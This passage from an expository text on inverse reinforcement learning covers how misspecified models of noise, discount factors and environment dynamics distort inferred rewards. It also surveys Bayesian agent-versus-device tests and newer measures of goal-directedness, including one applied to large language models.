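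Both methods also require the agent to make the same kinds of mistakes on the new tasks as on the known ones. In these experiments a simulator supplied the known rewards, but to get them for an elephant, researchers would first have to assume what elephants want on some occasions.

### Evidence from inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how an agent reaches its decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably has the weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the stronger one. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

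If Alice were a program, an observer could settle the question by reading her code. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no such labels, so an observer who looks inside an animal must also assume what its signals mean. The studies that compared inferred rewards with dopamine in mice faced the same difficulty.

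### How wrong the model can be

Many observers have a behavioural model that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one in this case. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the rule the agent follows. Each maps a reward to a policy. If the agent's reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers a reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). The model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if R is always within ε of R*. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, that f differs from g, and that R would be within ε of R* if the agent did follow f.

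To measure the distance between two rewards, Skalse and Abate replace each with the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and by redistribution between next states. They scale the results to length 1 and halve the distance between them. The final value is 0 if the two rewards rank policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used a yes-or-no test that did not distinguish small errors from large ones.

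For the standard noisy models, f is ε-robust exactly when the agent always behaves as f predicts for some reward within ε of its own. f still meets this condition if only its noise level is wrong. An elephant whose choices are noisier than the observer thinks behaves like a less noisy one with all its rewards shrunk by the same factor, which does not change how they rank policies.

Small errors in the policy can do more harm. Suppose an elephant visits the west pool 50.1% of the time and the observer's estimate is 49.9%. The observer then infers a slight preference for the east pool, which reverses the ranking and puts the inferred reward at distance 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness, including the standard noisy ones. Fixing the overall size of the rewards does not help, they show, because shaping can make a reward large without making the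 agent's preferences any stronger. The weakness matters for agents that are nearly indifferent between some plans. An elephant that visits the west pool 80% of the time would still appear to prefer it after an error of 0.2 percentage points.

Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an observer to infer a reward that predicts the wrong behaviour. Suppose an elephant can walk straight to a river or go by way of a salt lick. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the lick and 0 for every other move. Its discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. Under that assumption, one reward that fits its behaviour gives −179 for reaching the lick and 200 for walking on to the river, because −179 + 0.9 × 200 = 1. With the elephant's real discount factor, the detour would be worth −179 + 0.89 × 200 = −1, so an elephant with this reward would avoid the lick.

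Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions matter, the usual models are not ε-robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor for any ε below 0.5. This is because two rewards with almost opposite rankings can lead to the same behaviour, so whichever reward the observer infers must be about 0.5 or more away from one of them.

The same limit applies when the observer is wrong about the environment, but the cause is redistribution of reward between next states rather than shaping. If the observer believes that the elephant succeeds in wading across the river 90% of the time, and the real rate is 89%, a reward that fits the elephant's behaviour at the believed rate can give wading any average value at the real rate.

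Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these are worst-case results. The misleading reward for the salt lick contains numbers about 200 times as large as the preference it explains. If the observer only considered rewards between −10 and 10, every reward that fits would make the detour worth between 0.9 and 1.1 at the elephant's real discount factor. Such limits help only if the true reward lies within them. A wrong assumption also matters less if the observer only wants to find the best policy. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary of an earlier result by Skalse and Abate, an observer who assumes the agent is noisily rational will still find the best policies if the real agent takes the best actions most often.

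Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they are more hopeful, because they give conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and they support this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions require a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and a mathematical property that may not hold in typical problems. They also object to measuring the error by the plain distance between rewards, since R and −R are close by that measure if both are small.

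A bias can even help the observer infer what a person wants, if the observer models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent would walk away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards beyond it. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their direction reveals which reward they prefer.

People do not always discount future rewards at a constant rate. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but some of them would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. No constant discount factor produces this reversal, so models of it use hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that an observer generally cannot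 identify the best policy for such agents from their behaviour, even if the observer knows how they discount.

More recent work has looked for wrong assumptions that do less damage. *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, published in October 2026, studies an agent that learns by trial and error which of several options pays best. In one test with four options and 2,000 rounds, the observer was wrong about the agent's initial uncertainty about one option. The errors in the inferred rewards were largest early on and generally shrank as the agent gathered experience, because its initial beliefs mattered less. Being wrong about the form of the agent's randomness also caused errors.

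*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for an expert that acts as if its reward were slightly different from its true one. The learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour, provided the same altered reward explains the expert in every environment. A wrong noise level meets this condition because it only rescales the reward, but a wrong discount factor generally doesn't, because the reward needed to compensate changes with the environment.

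There is often no sign that the behavioural model is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that its method still returns a well-defined reward in that case, although that reward may not be the agent's own. The paper's error bounds cover mistakes in estimating the policy and the values, but not mistakes in the model.

### Agents and devices

So far the observer has assumed that the moving object wants something. A falling stone wants nothing, yet it obeys the Newtonian rule exactly, with φ = −gz, where z is its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Moreno-Bote's formula even gives a reward function for gravitation. A good fit is therefore evidence of a goal only if the goal explains the motion better than an account without one.

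*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its physical workings and predicting it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and compares the two kinds of explanation. Newton's laws are the better explanation of a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's connections.

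To make the comparison exact, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule. A *device* responds directly to its inputs, while an *agent* chooses actions that usually serve a goal. They calculate the probability of the observed actions under a weighted average of all the devices they consider, M_d, and under a similar average of agents, M_g. If the observer starts out thinking that both kinds are equally likely, then

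P(agent | track) = M_g/(M_g + M_d).

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and what was in front of it. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took a best action, with an unknown error rate. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each track's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

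| Track | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results mostly agree with common sense. The long route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's behaviour, because a simple device would be unlikely to reach the balloon at all. Random movement fits neither explanation well, but the device explanation is more likely, with a probability of 92%.

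The answers depend on which agents the observer considers. For the track that changes direction, the figure is 30.3 if agents can switch goals. It is 92.1 if their goal is fixed, and the device model then fits far better. The list of goals contained only balloons, and the agent model might have fit the triangle that turned at walls better if "stay close to walls" had been on the list. The method also defines agents as roughly rational, so it excludes an agent that works against its own reward without testing for one.

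The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. The track to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is a device, but an observer who began by thinking that agents were 10,000 times rarer than devices would still conclude that the triangle was a device.

Orseau and colleagues consider basing each device's prior probability on the length of its shortest program. One possible device is a planner with a goal built in, so the length of that planner's description limits how strongly the evidence can favour the agent explanation, however long the trajectory is. Penalising programs that take a long time to run weakens this limit, but the penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability.

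### Measures of goal-directedness

Later measures give a degree of goal-directedness instead of choosing between two categories. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses two methods of generating random policies, one of which tends to produce more goal-directed policies. It scores an observed policy by dividing its probability under that method by its probability under the other. For example, a policy that made up 2% of the more goal-directed sample and 0.1% of the other would score 20. The score therefore depends on how the observer generates the two samples, much as the Bayesian comparison depends on its priors.

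In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott (2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but measures how much a utility function helps predict the agent's choices. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares the predictions of the best-fitting noisily optimal agent with those of random guessing. For the elephant that took the path to the pool 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives that path a probability of 0.8, while guessing gives it 0.5. The average gain in log-probability is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 per choice. It would be 0.69 if the elephant always went to the pool and 0 if it chose at random. An observer who doesn't know the utility function can use the measure to search a set of candidates.

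A capable agent that does not try can get the same result on a task as a weak one that tries hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. If a model builds a tower of 14 blocks when random choices would give 10 and its measured skills would allow 20, its score is (14 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.4. A score above 1 shows that the researchers underestimated the agent's abilities. Because the task must be known in advance, this method can measure how fully an agent pursues a given goal but cannot be used to discover an unknown one.

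*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals in a system's internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Orseau and colleagues already present their definition of agency as relative to the observer. Observers can still agree when the evidence is strong enough. For example, someone who initially thought devices were ten times as common as agents would put the odds that the triangle was an agent at about 94 to 1 after watching it go straight to the magenta balloon.
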